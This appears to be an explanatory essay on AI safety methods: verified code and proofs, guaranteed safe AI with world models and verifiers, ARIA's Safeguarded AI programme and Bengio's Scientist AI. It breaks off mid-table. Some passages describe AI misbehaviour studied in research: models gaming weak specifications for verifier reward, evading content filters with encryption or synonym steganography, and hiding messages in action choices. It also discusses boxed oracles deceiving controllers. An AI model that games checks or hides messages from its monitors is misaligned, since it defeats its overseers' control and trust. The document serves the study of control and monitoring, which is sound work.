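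It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. A deceptive AI can withhold a proof, but it cannot make a sound checker accept a false one, so Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. The AI could still prove that the code meets a worthless specification, or exploit a bug like those users found in Lean in 2026. Some verifiers are also much larger than the Metamath checker. Dafny and Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, pass most of the reasoning to an automated solver, which users must also trust.

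A regulator cannot have one checker that takes any program, without an accompanying proof, and correctly decides whether it is safe. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a certain password, it could also be used to decide whether any program $P$ finishes. A programmer would write a program $Q$ that runs $P$ with its output hidden and then prints the password, so that $Q$ prints the password only if $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether any given program finishes.

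The theorem applies to arbitrary programs, but a developer can require a proof with each program and reject any that comes without one. This excludes some safe programs, but every accepted program meets the specification. Programmers can also write code that is easy to prove correct. For example, no general method can decide whether any given loop ends, but a loop that counts from 1 to 100 obviously does.

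### One small task, from specification to proof

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers. A first attempt in Dafny requires only that the result is in order:

```
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
{
  r := [];
}
```

This program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two entries in the wrong order, so the proof succeeds although the program is useless. Requiring the result to be as long as the input would not be enough, because a list of zeros would pass. The developer has to require that the result contains the same numbers, each as many times as before. Dafny expresses this with `multiset`, which counts how often each entry occurs. The following program is meant to satisfy both requirements:

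```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
{
  r := [];
  var n := 0;
  while n < |a|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |a|
    invariant Sorted(r)
    invariant multiset(r) == multiset(a[..n])
  {
    var k := 0;
    while k < |r| && r[k] <= a[n]
      invariant 0 <= k <= |r|
      invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> r[i] <= a[n]
    { k := k + 1; }
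    assert r == r[..k] + r[k..];
    assert a[..n+1] == a[..n] + [a[n]];
    r := r[..k] + [a[n]] + r[k..];
    n := n + 1;
  }
  assert a[..n] == a;
}
```

The program inserts each input number in turn into a sorted list, `r`. The main invariants are that `r` is sorted and contains exactly the first `n` numbers of the input. Both are true at the start, when `r` is empty and `n` is 0. The inner loop then finds the position `k` where the next number belongs. Every entry before `k` is no larger than the new number, and the entry at `k`, if there is one, is larger. Since `r` is sorted, all later entries are larger too, so inserting the number at `k` keeps the list in order. When the outer loop ends, `n` is the length of the input, so `r` contains all of it. The lines that begin with `assert` are hints for the verifier.

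The specification still sets no limit on running time. For a million numbers in random order, this program makes about 250 billion comparisons, while a standard method such as merge sort needs about 20 million.

### What verified software used to cost

People wrote the first large verified programs by hand. The kernel, or core, of the seL4 operating system has about 8,700 lines of C. *seL4* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, reports that designing and coding the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20. Eleven of those 20 went into the proof itself, and the rest into reusable tools and libraries. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years.

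CompCert, a C compiler proved to produce machine code that behaves as the original program does, took less labour. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), its creator, Xavier Leroy, put the work at about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. About 14 per cent of the lines define the compiler and 76 per cent prove it correct, or five or six lines of proof for each line of compiler. That ratio is within the range of three to ten that Tan considers common in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), an MIT master's thesis.

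### What AI has changed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and ten colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine language models could write both code and proof from a formal specification. Most tasks were short, and the models had five attempts at each, or ten for the arithmetic of very large numbers. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models | Large-number arithmetic, at least one model |
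|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5 | 82.2 | 48.4 |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9 | 44.3 | 4.8 |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |

In his talk, Tegmark counts a task as solved if at least one model solved it, so his results are higher than a user of any single model would get. He also cites a rise from 68 to 96 per cent in one year on an easier test, where the AI only has to get existing code through the Dafny verifier. The 68 per cent came from one model, but the 96 per cent came from several combined. The best single model scored 89 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

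The researchers had to guard against cheating. A model could insert a command that makes the verifier assume the goal, or replace a requirement with one that is always true. The test program rejected such commands and prevented models from editing the specification, but it could not detect a specification that was already too weak. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications badly translated from another language. The models had solved those tasks as written, but the resulting programs may not do what the original task required.

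By 2026 AI could write much harder proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a Coq framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single lemma can take an expert days to prove. The model worked in an ordinary coding tool, received Coq's error messages and could try each lemma up to thirty times. It proved all of them, as well as 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI provers had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems in easier collections.

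This task was easier than verifying new software because people had already written the statement of every lemma, which divided the argument into thousands of manageable steps. Human proofs of the Iris lemmas have also been public for years, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects. It turned 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications, and asked agents to write the code and prove every specification within 90 minutes. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 27 projects, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The GPT-5.5 agent proved 87 per cent of the specifications. Many of the rest depended on shared lemmas that the agent would have had to invent, whereas Iris had supplied its lemmas.

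The projects were small, but the proofs were long. A typical attempt by GPT-5.5 had 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof per line of code. AI has thus reduced the human work of proving far more than it has reduced the length of the proofs. Cryptography remains hard to verify even though its specifications are relatively clear. Tegmark's group is trying to verify the messaging app Signal, but Tan reports weak early results on a benchmark made from a cryptographic library that Signal uses.

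Some agents made the proofs easier by writing slower code. Ye and colleagues found five attempts in which the agent had replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. These agents proved all 250 specifications, but only 201 when they had to keep the original code. The simpler programs were correct, only slower. To prevent the slowdown, a developer would have to include running time in the specification, which makes the proof harder again.

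### Getting the specification right

As proofs take less effort, specifications make up a larger share of the work. Tan trained language models on Dafny tasks by rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted their programs. The reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but partly because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications, as a program that returns the empty list does. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's messages. Training then raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. A weak specification thus does more damage in training than in a single test, because the model learns to exploit similar weaknesses in other tasks.

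*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a good formal specification helps AI with everyday programming. It includes specifications for 500 problems that users had reported in real Python projects. In one of them, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram, and the specification requires the edges of the plot to line up exactly with the outermost points. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0 per cent of the problems without a formal specification and 95.1 per cent with a correct one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones covered only part of the required behaviour.

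Tests would have missed many of the errors, since about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong. But the proofs depend on unproven steps. To keep the work manageable, Ma and colleagues made assumptions about how the unchanged parts of each project behave, and tested those assumptions on many inputs. They also had to translate between Python and the verifier's language, and AI auditors checked that the two versions matched.

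If people have to write or check every specification, as Tegmark and Omohundro want, human labour will limit how much software AI can verify. The problems in this test were small, with fixes of 14 lines on average. Formal statements can take even experts a long time to write; Tan cites a project in which a team of mathematicians needed a month to translate one theorem's statement into Lean.

### Extracting a program from a trained network

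All these programs start from a task people have described, so they don't show whether an AI can export what a network has learned from data. Michaud, Liao and colleagues tried this with small networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one entry at a time and keep a running record in a set of numbers called the hidden state.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly in tests, then simplifies its weights without reducing its accuracy. Next, it looks for clusters among the hidden states and labels each cluster with whole numbers or bits. It then records the network's behaviour in a table that gives the next state and output for each state and input. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as a Python program.

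One network learned to add two binary numbers from examples. The main part of the extracted program is

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, `b` is the digit carried over from the previous step, and `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method that children learn at school, in binary. In all eight combinations of digits,

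$$b + c + d = \text{next\_a} + 2\,\text{next\_b},$$

so each step writes the correct digit and carries the correct amount. Induction extends this to numbers of any length. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers, including those that were never in the test set, although they had to do this part by hand.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when researchers showed it examples and asked for a program. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. It succeeded at adding up the last seven numbers in a list and simulating a falling object, but failed at finding the largest number so far, checking whether brackets balance and adding numbers in any base from 3 to 7. The benchmark includes only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so in all 30 failures the network had a working algorithm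 that MIPS could not extract.

Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states were noisy, so the table had a few wrong entries and no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored a quantity that varied continuously, so there was no finite table to extract. The largest of these networks had a hidden state of 81 numbers. Michaud and colleagues call the work a modest first attempt and leave transformers for later.

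### How much knowledge can become code

In his talk, Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with the network's intelligence. Cats cannot write programs, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. Tegmark adds that if AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found a new way to fly a rocket to a space station, engineers would ask him for the code and verify it rather than send him up to steer. If the conjecture is true, a more intelligent AI would be easier to replace with software that people can trust.

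Tegmark's argument does not apply to every skill. A physicist may be able to write a program that steers a rocket but not one that recognises her mother's face. Her knowledge of physics consists largely of rules that she can state, but she recognises faces without knowing how. Someone who knew no physics would recognise faces just as well and be just as unable to explain how. A more intelligent system may be able to export more skills but not a larger share of its skills, because it also acquires more skills that it cannot explain.

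The example is a weaker objection to the proposal's second method, in which another AI reads the network's weights. The physicist cannot inspect her own neurons, whereas an AI can examine every number in a network. But access to the weights is not enough, because simply writing out all of a network's multiplications and additions produces a program that is as hard to verify as the network. A useful extraction has to find a structure that makes a proof feasible, as MIPS did for addition.

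A program for recognising faces, like a pedestrian detector, would lack a specification even if its code were readable. Engineers building a rocket that docks by camera might therefore prove the steering code correct and still need an unverified network to interpret the images. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, which is most plausible for the steering because it has both a compact algorithm and a clear specification.

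Proof benchmarks measure how well models meet specifications that people wrote, so better results on them are not evidence for the conjecture. To test it directly, researchers could have models of increasing ability write programs that export their skill at the same tasks, such as translation, chess and image recognition. They could then compare each program's score with that of the model it came from. If the conjecture is right, programs from stronger models should lose a smaller share of the original model's performance.

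## Checking an AI's proposed actions against a world model

If nobody can turn a network's skill into verified code, the network has to stay in the finished product. Guaranteed safe AI, a design that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in a 2024 paper, keeps the network and proves nothing about its weights. The network proposes an action, and a separate verifier allows it only after showing, with a mathematical model of the surroundings, that the consequences are acceptable. Several contributors to the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, already had similar research plans when they noticed the overlap at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

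### World model, specification and verifier

Under the paper's definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which its developers produce from three components. The specification states how much risk is acceptable, which is ideally decided through public deliberation. The world model covers every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and over-approximates those effects where feasible. The verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, an upper bound on the probability that it fails, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases.

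Without a world model, a verifier could show that a controller never requests more than a certain voltage, but not that the lights stay on.

The model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. If records show that a pump fails on one day in a thousand, the model can use that probability. Often nobody can justify a probability, such as when predicting what a particular pedestrian will do next. In those cases, the model lists a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification for each one.

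Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot read |
| 2 | Cause-and-effect models from a learning system, which people test against known scientific models |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
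| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

One system can combine models of differing rigor, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, a language model could draft the world model as a readable program, or a neural network could learn it from data, as in Bengio's proposal for a predictor without goals.

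Checking actions against a world model may be easier than making the network readable, because a world can be simpler to describe than the skill of acting in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down everything a strong chess program has learned. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open which approach is easier in other domains.

### A water tank

A tank that holds 10 units of water stands at 8.5. A network chooses the inflow $u$ for each step, and at least 0.5 units flow out in the same time. If $d$ is the outflow, the next level is

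$$x' = 8.5 + u - d, \qquad d \ge 0.5.$$

The specification is that $x'$ never exceeds 10. The highest possible level is $8.5 + u - 0.5$, so the verifier can approve any inflow up to 2.0. If the network proposes 1.8, the verifier approves it because the level cannot rise above 9.8, but it rejects 2.3 because the level could reach 10.3.

The verifier needs no information about how the network chose 1.8, so the operator can replace the network with a better one and keep the same model, specification and verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to reduce the safety tax, since developers would do most of the work once instead of repeating it for every new AI system.

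If the engineers cannot rule out a blocked outlet, the outflow could be zero, and the highest inflow that the verifier can approve falls to 1.5. If the outlet is working, the operator gives up a quarter of the inflow without preventing any spill. A sensor that confirmed an outflow of at least 0.5 would restore the limit to 2.0. The performance gap in this design depends heavily on how much the engineers know about the surroundings, and a faster verifier would not reduce it here.

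The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the engineers assume an outflow of 0.5 but the outlet is blocked, the verifier approves an inflow of 2.0 and the level reaches 10.5. The tank overflows even though every step of the proof is correct.

### Falling back on a simpler controller

When an action fails the check, something still has to control the tank. Control engineers have long used the simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performing advanced controller with a simple baseline controller they trust. The baseline takes over when the advanced controller might lead the system into danger.

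Nora Ammann recommends a variant called the black-box simplex architecture. Its verifier only has to show that the baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety after the advanced controller's next action, not that the advanced controller will keep the system safe forever. The verifier looks a few steps ahead, and if the advanced controller is about to move the system into a state from which the baseline couldn't return it to safety, the baseline takes over first.

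For the tank, the baseline could simply close the inlet valve. Suppose that the valve closes slowly and can reduce the inflow by only 1 unit per step. An inflow of 2.0 is safe for one step, since the level reaches 10.0 at most. In the next step, however, the valve still admits 1.0, and the level could rise to 10.5. A recoverable inflow between 1 and 2 has to satisfy

$$(8.5 + u - 0.5) + (u - 1) - 0.5 \le 10,$$

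so the limit is 1.75. At that setting, the highest possible levels are 9.75, then 10.0, then 9.5 once the valve has closed. The slow valve costs an eighth of the inflow, even if the baseline never has to take over.

Some systems cannot safely stop at once. A self-driving car, for example, cannot switch off its controller in the middle of a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues want such a car to have one or more backup systems that follow a smaller set of core safety rules and rely on weaker assumptions about the road. The backup has to work in the situations that the main world model failed to cover.

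### Monitoring and short horizons

A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows. If the tank starts at 7.0 and takes in 1.0, the level should end no higher than 7.5. A reading of 8.0 means that nothing flowed out, so the system can close the valve long before the tank is full. But if the outlet first gets blocked when the tank is at 8.5 and the inflow is 2.0, the tank overflows before the monitor can react.

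Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer who attended the workshop where the paper was developed, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed the guarantee. This is a stronger objection to the word "guaranteed" than to the design, because the proof holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is.

Developers can also approve an AI system for a limited time. If the verifier has not approved the next period when the current one ends, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. Short periods are easier to verify because uncertainty accumulates over time. If the outflow can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 per step and the inflow is fixed in advance, the tank's possible levels after one step span 1 unit. After ten steps they span 10 units, the whole height of the tank. Each extra step also adds another chance that the world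 model is wrong.

A verifier with a short time horizon can miss slow harms. One that looks only a week ahead would approve a drug whose side effects appear after five years. A longer horizon would catch the side effects only if the world model included them.

### The price of caution on a road

Driving shows how assumptions and computing time affect performance. The following figures are a calculation and not measurements of a real car. Two cars travel at speed $v$, and the car behind must be able to stop if the one in front brakes as hard as possible. If the rear car reacts after a delay $\rho$, it needs a gap of

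$$g = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{front}}},$$

where the two values of $b$ are the braking rates. At 30 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking rates of 6 for the rear car and 8 for the front one, the gap is about 34 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane can then carry about 2,800 cars an hour.

A verifier without data on whether the road is wet must allow for weaker braking. If the rear car might slow at only 4 m/s², the gap grows to 71 metres and the lane carries about 1,400 cars an hour, half as many as on a dry road. Slow verification also reduces capacity. An extra half-second of delay on a dry road adds 15 metres to the gap and cuts capacity by more than a quarter.

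To measure the slowdown in practice, an evaluator would compare the same controller's journey times on the same routes with and without the verifier.

### When the network is more capable than its checker

Many companies run filters that search a language model's answers for forbidden content. A capable model can get around such a filter by encrypting dangerous instructions for a reader who has the key, because the filter then receives only characters that look random. It could also hide a message in ordinary prose through its choice of synonyms. Cryptographers proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter with much less computing power than the model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They also found settings in which filtering the answers is infeasible.

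In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier blocks every action that it cannot show to be safe, whereas a filter blocks only what it detects as dangerous. The verifier would block an encrypted message, for example, unless the sender could prove it harmless. This rule is much stronger than a filter's, but it covers only the effects that the world model includes.

Even the tank's inflow could carry a hidden message. If the network can set the valve anywhere from 0 to 2.0 in increments of 0.0001, it has 20,001 options, enough to convey about 14 bits of information at each time step. A person or another AI system with access to the valve's records could read the message, and a model that describes only water levels would not cover the consequences. Limiting the network to increments of 0.1 reduces the message to about 4 bits per time step and lowers the inflow by less than 0.1 units.

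Ammann goes further and proposes requiring a proof that the network's answer is the only one that meets the specification. The network can then only give that answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit. This is a strong defence for problems with a single solution, but most practical problems have many. A rail operator could make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest timetable, with a rule for breaking ties, but the network would then have to prove that no cheaper timetable exists. That is usually much harder than proving that the trains do not collide. Ammann would also accept a weaker limit on how much information the network's choice of answer can carry.

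### Models of people, biology and language

Andrew Dickson, in an essay on the limits of formal verification, and Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk and later comments, doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. A proof about a tank needs one equation, but predicting the harm from a new virus or a persuasive message would require modeling bodies, minds and societies. Hatfield-Dodds finds it laughable to claim that useful over-approximations of these systems are feasible, or that people will be able to specify and verify worthwhile safety properties.

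Ammann again replies that a model can be reliable without being complete. Her example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but a simplified version with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The example supports the claim that simple models can be useful, but it doesn't show that they can support a proof, because nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber. Ammann acknowledges this and would add a monitor and a backup controller.

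Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model. This argument shows that accurate predictions are possible, but the design also needs a model that people can audit, and a network may predict the world well without anyone being able to write down how.

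They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage for an auditor. But the methods do not all need the same assumptions. For example, a test drive on a public road needs no model of pedestrians because real ones are there, although the results may not carry over to other roads.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. One solution is to assume that they might do anything physically possible. That works for a warehouse robot, which can keep its distance because there is a limit to how fast people can run. It fails for an AI that gives advice, because a person who might do anything might respond to any sentence by hurting someone, so the verifier would have to block every sentence. To let any advice through, the model has to exclude some human reactions, and nobody knows how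 to prove that those reactions never occur.

Ammann accepts much of this. She has doubts about chatbots because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their actions average out, as electricity demand does across a city. She agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that reasoning about the weights of large models is intractable, but replies that the design never requires it.

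For the remaining domains, she argues that a specification can simply list the states a system must not enter, with a separate requirement for its usefulness. Engineers don't need to write down everything people value. The tank and the power grid fit this description well.

Her concession leaves a dispute about how widely the method applies. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite powerful general AI to show that the method is important, but cite closed, well-understood domains to show that it is feasible. Another critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work such domains cover, and Ammann gives no figure. She expects that developers could apply the same workflow to many narrow tasks, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage that other, unverified AI systems could do. If she is right, the method is useful even where it cannot replace a general assistant, though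 it does not make that assistant safe.

### Screening for viruses

DNA synthesis is a useful test case for the dispute because both sides discuss it. Dickson argues that society should not expect provably safe DNA synthesisers. He thinks predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body molecule by molecule.

Ammann answers that a screener only has to establish that a virus cannot infect people, not predict how ill someone will become. A computer could pair each protein that the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, there are 90,000 pairs to check, which would take far less computation than simulating a body.

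Ammann has the better argument here. A rule that excludes too much can be much simpler than an exact prediction. The number of pairs also doesn't show whether the model of each pair is accurate enough for a proof. Proteins bend and move, and a single missed interaction would make the result unsound. A learned predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time would be useful for screening but would not provide a guarantee.

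The list of pairs may also be incomplete. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, and herpesviruses need several of their proteins to work together, so a method that checks one pair of proteins at a time could miss both. Scientists could add these routes, but the proof would still depend on there being no others. The specification is also narrow, since a toxin can harm people without infecting anyone. Dickson therefore overstates how much must be simulated, but Ammann's method can't provide a guarantee until biologists can show that the list of routes is complete and the model of each one is sound.

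Such a rule would exclude useful gene therapies. To allow more of them, Ammann proposes building a library of antibodies that neutralise the flagged proteins, and refusing synthesis only when no antibody works. She says the whole plan is too hard for current capabilities, but she expects progress in AI to help.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds calls guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration prove him wrong. The largest attempt to provide one is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director.

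The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, had a technical aim and a political one. According to Ammann's summary in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, the technical aim was to show that frontier AI can deliver economic value in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The political aim was to use that result to help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", the programme's name for systems that verify what an AI proposes.

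ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. The tools were to include a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, includes 22 on the theory alone. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine British teams would work on applications.

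ARIA planned a single award of £18 million for the machine learning. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (June 2025), describes a secure facility in which frontier AI would stay contained while it produced narrower AI applications with proofs. The recipient had to be a non-profit body in the UK with strong security and at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA intended to choose two to four application areas by July 2026 and to have products or pilot projects in use by the end of 2027.

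ARIA never made the £18 million award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview from 28 November, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also exceeded expectations. He now thought that general models would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop anyway, and he had concluded that he would probably reject all the applicants. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

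ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. In 2026 it also dropped the next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a reason related to the programme's political aim, which was to offer a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service. That aim rested on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

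The pivot is weak evidence about whether guaranteed safe AI can compete. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before it began, so nobody had compared a system behind a gatekeeper with an unverified one. Dalrymple's reasoning is encouraging for part of the design, because general models that can write world models and proofs would make both easier to produce. But it weakens the case for training a separate, specialised AI for the purpose, since frontier companies might overtake it before it was ready. The pivot also shows that developers did not wait for a verifiable alternative before releasing powerful models.

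The new projects test a different claim. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Such a firewall is conventional software with a proof, like the seL4 kernel, and can run without a neural network proposing actions. If it worked, it would support the case for AI-written proofs, but it would not show that a gatekeeper can control a capable AI with an acceptable loss of performance.

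The cybersecurity work has a budget of £20 million, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay announcing it. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice for applicants lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified components, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them. The attackers test what the builders produce in each eight-week cycle. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects, with targets ranging from code on millions of Android devices to software that confines AI agents, which is the closest to the original aim.

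Work on physical systems is less advanced. A team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the supply processes and is working with industrial partners. Ammann still wants the programme to move on to systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and to certify how the three behave together. By October 2026, ARIA had not announced a finished system of this kind, so Hatfield-Dodds still had no demonstration to judge.

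## Training a predictor that has no goals of its own

Any system that checks an AI's actions needs a model of what those actions will do, and nobody can write one by hand for medicine, politics or conversation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose training a neural network to make these predictions. Their design, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own. It would form hypotheses that explain its data, weigh them by the evidence and answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it.

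An AI that only answers questions can still be dangerous if it has goals. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke consider an AI that is sealed in a box, wants to escape, and could trick its controllers through its answers. One remedy they propose is to let it choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. LawZero hopes to avoid such tight limits by training a network that never acquires goals.

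Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace unwanted goals to two parts of ordinary training. Language models learn to imitate text written by people with goals, and developers then reward them for how their answers affect human raters. Scientist AI changes both the data and the reward.

### Separating claims from facts

If the internet filled up with pages stating that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would learn to repeat the claim. Before Scientist AI is trained, a program would convert its training data, recording direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts. It would record almost everything else as something somebody said, with the source and date. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that although "The Sun revolves around the Earth"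 is false, it is true that Ptolemy wrote it.

The network then has to estimate whether the claim itself is true. Whenever it explains why an author wrote X, it must consider "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation. The ideal answer comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $D$:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}.$$

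Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of hypothesis $h$ before any data, which is higher for simpler hypotheses. Suppose a thousand websites copy a claim and would have done so whether or not it was true. The copies are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so they don't change its probability as an independent measurement would.

The ideal predictor averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by these probabilities. No computer can do this for every hypothesis about the world, so a neural network learns to approximate the result.

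Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion program must do but give no algorithm for it. They also assume that "X is true" will keep its intended meaning in subjects where almost all the data are claims. Developers could test this by checking whether the network gives consistent probabilities to paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

### Consequence invariance

A predictor can also become more accurate by changing the world to fit its predictions. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a footballer predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil. Consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive. It requires that training never reward a predictor for what happens when people receive its answers.

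This rules out training on user satisfaction or on success at tasks in the outside world. It even rules out choosing between two versions of the network by comparing their accuracy after release. Developers can still train the network to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, and add later events to the data for a new training run.

The formal definition uses a shuffle $\sigma$, which exchanges possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities. For a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, $\sigma$ could swap heads and tails. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if

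$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every question $y$, context $x$ and shuffle $\sigma$. It must therefore give heads and tails the same probability. A training objective $J$ is invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$, where $\sigma Q$ is the predictor that answers the shuffled questions. An objective with a bonus for heads fails this test. Each training update must also be as likely after the shuffle as before it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian predictor is invariant. They do not require this of every network along the way, since an untrained network makes lopsided errors.

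The definition still allows some goals. In one of their examples, a counter moves left or right at random, and the released forecast influences its direction. The setup is symmetric about zero. An invariant predictor can steer the counter towards zero, which mirroring leaves unchanged, but it cannot steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because the mirrored rule would steer it towards −5.

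Publishing a forecast can cause harm even if the forecast is correct. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability $q$ raises the chance to $0.05 + 0.9q$. The only forecast that is still correct after publication is 50 per cent, so publishing it makes failure ten times as likely. A separate program, the scaffold, therefore uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold.

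### A guardrail with three hypotheses

The 2026 design estimates harm by averaging over hypotheses, with a margin for error. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study more cautious rules. Suppose an AI agent at a waterworks proposes adding a new treatment chemical, and the guardrail blocks any action with a probability of harm above 5 per cent.

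| Hypothesis | Weight after the data | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical does not react with the pipes | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
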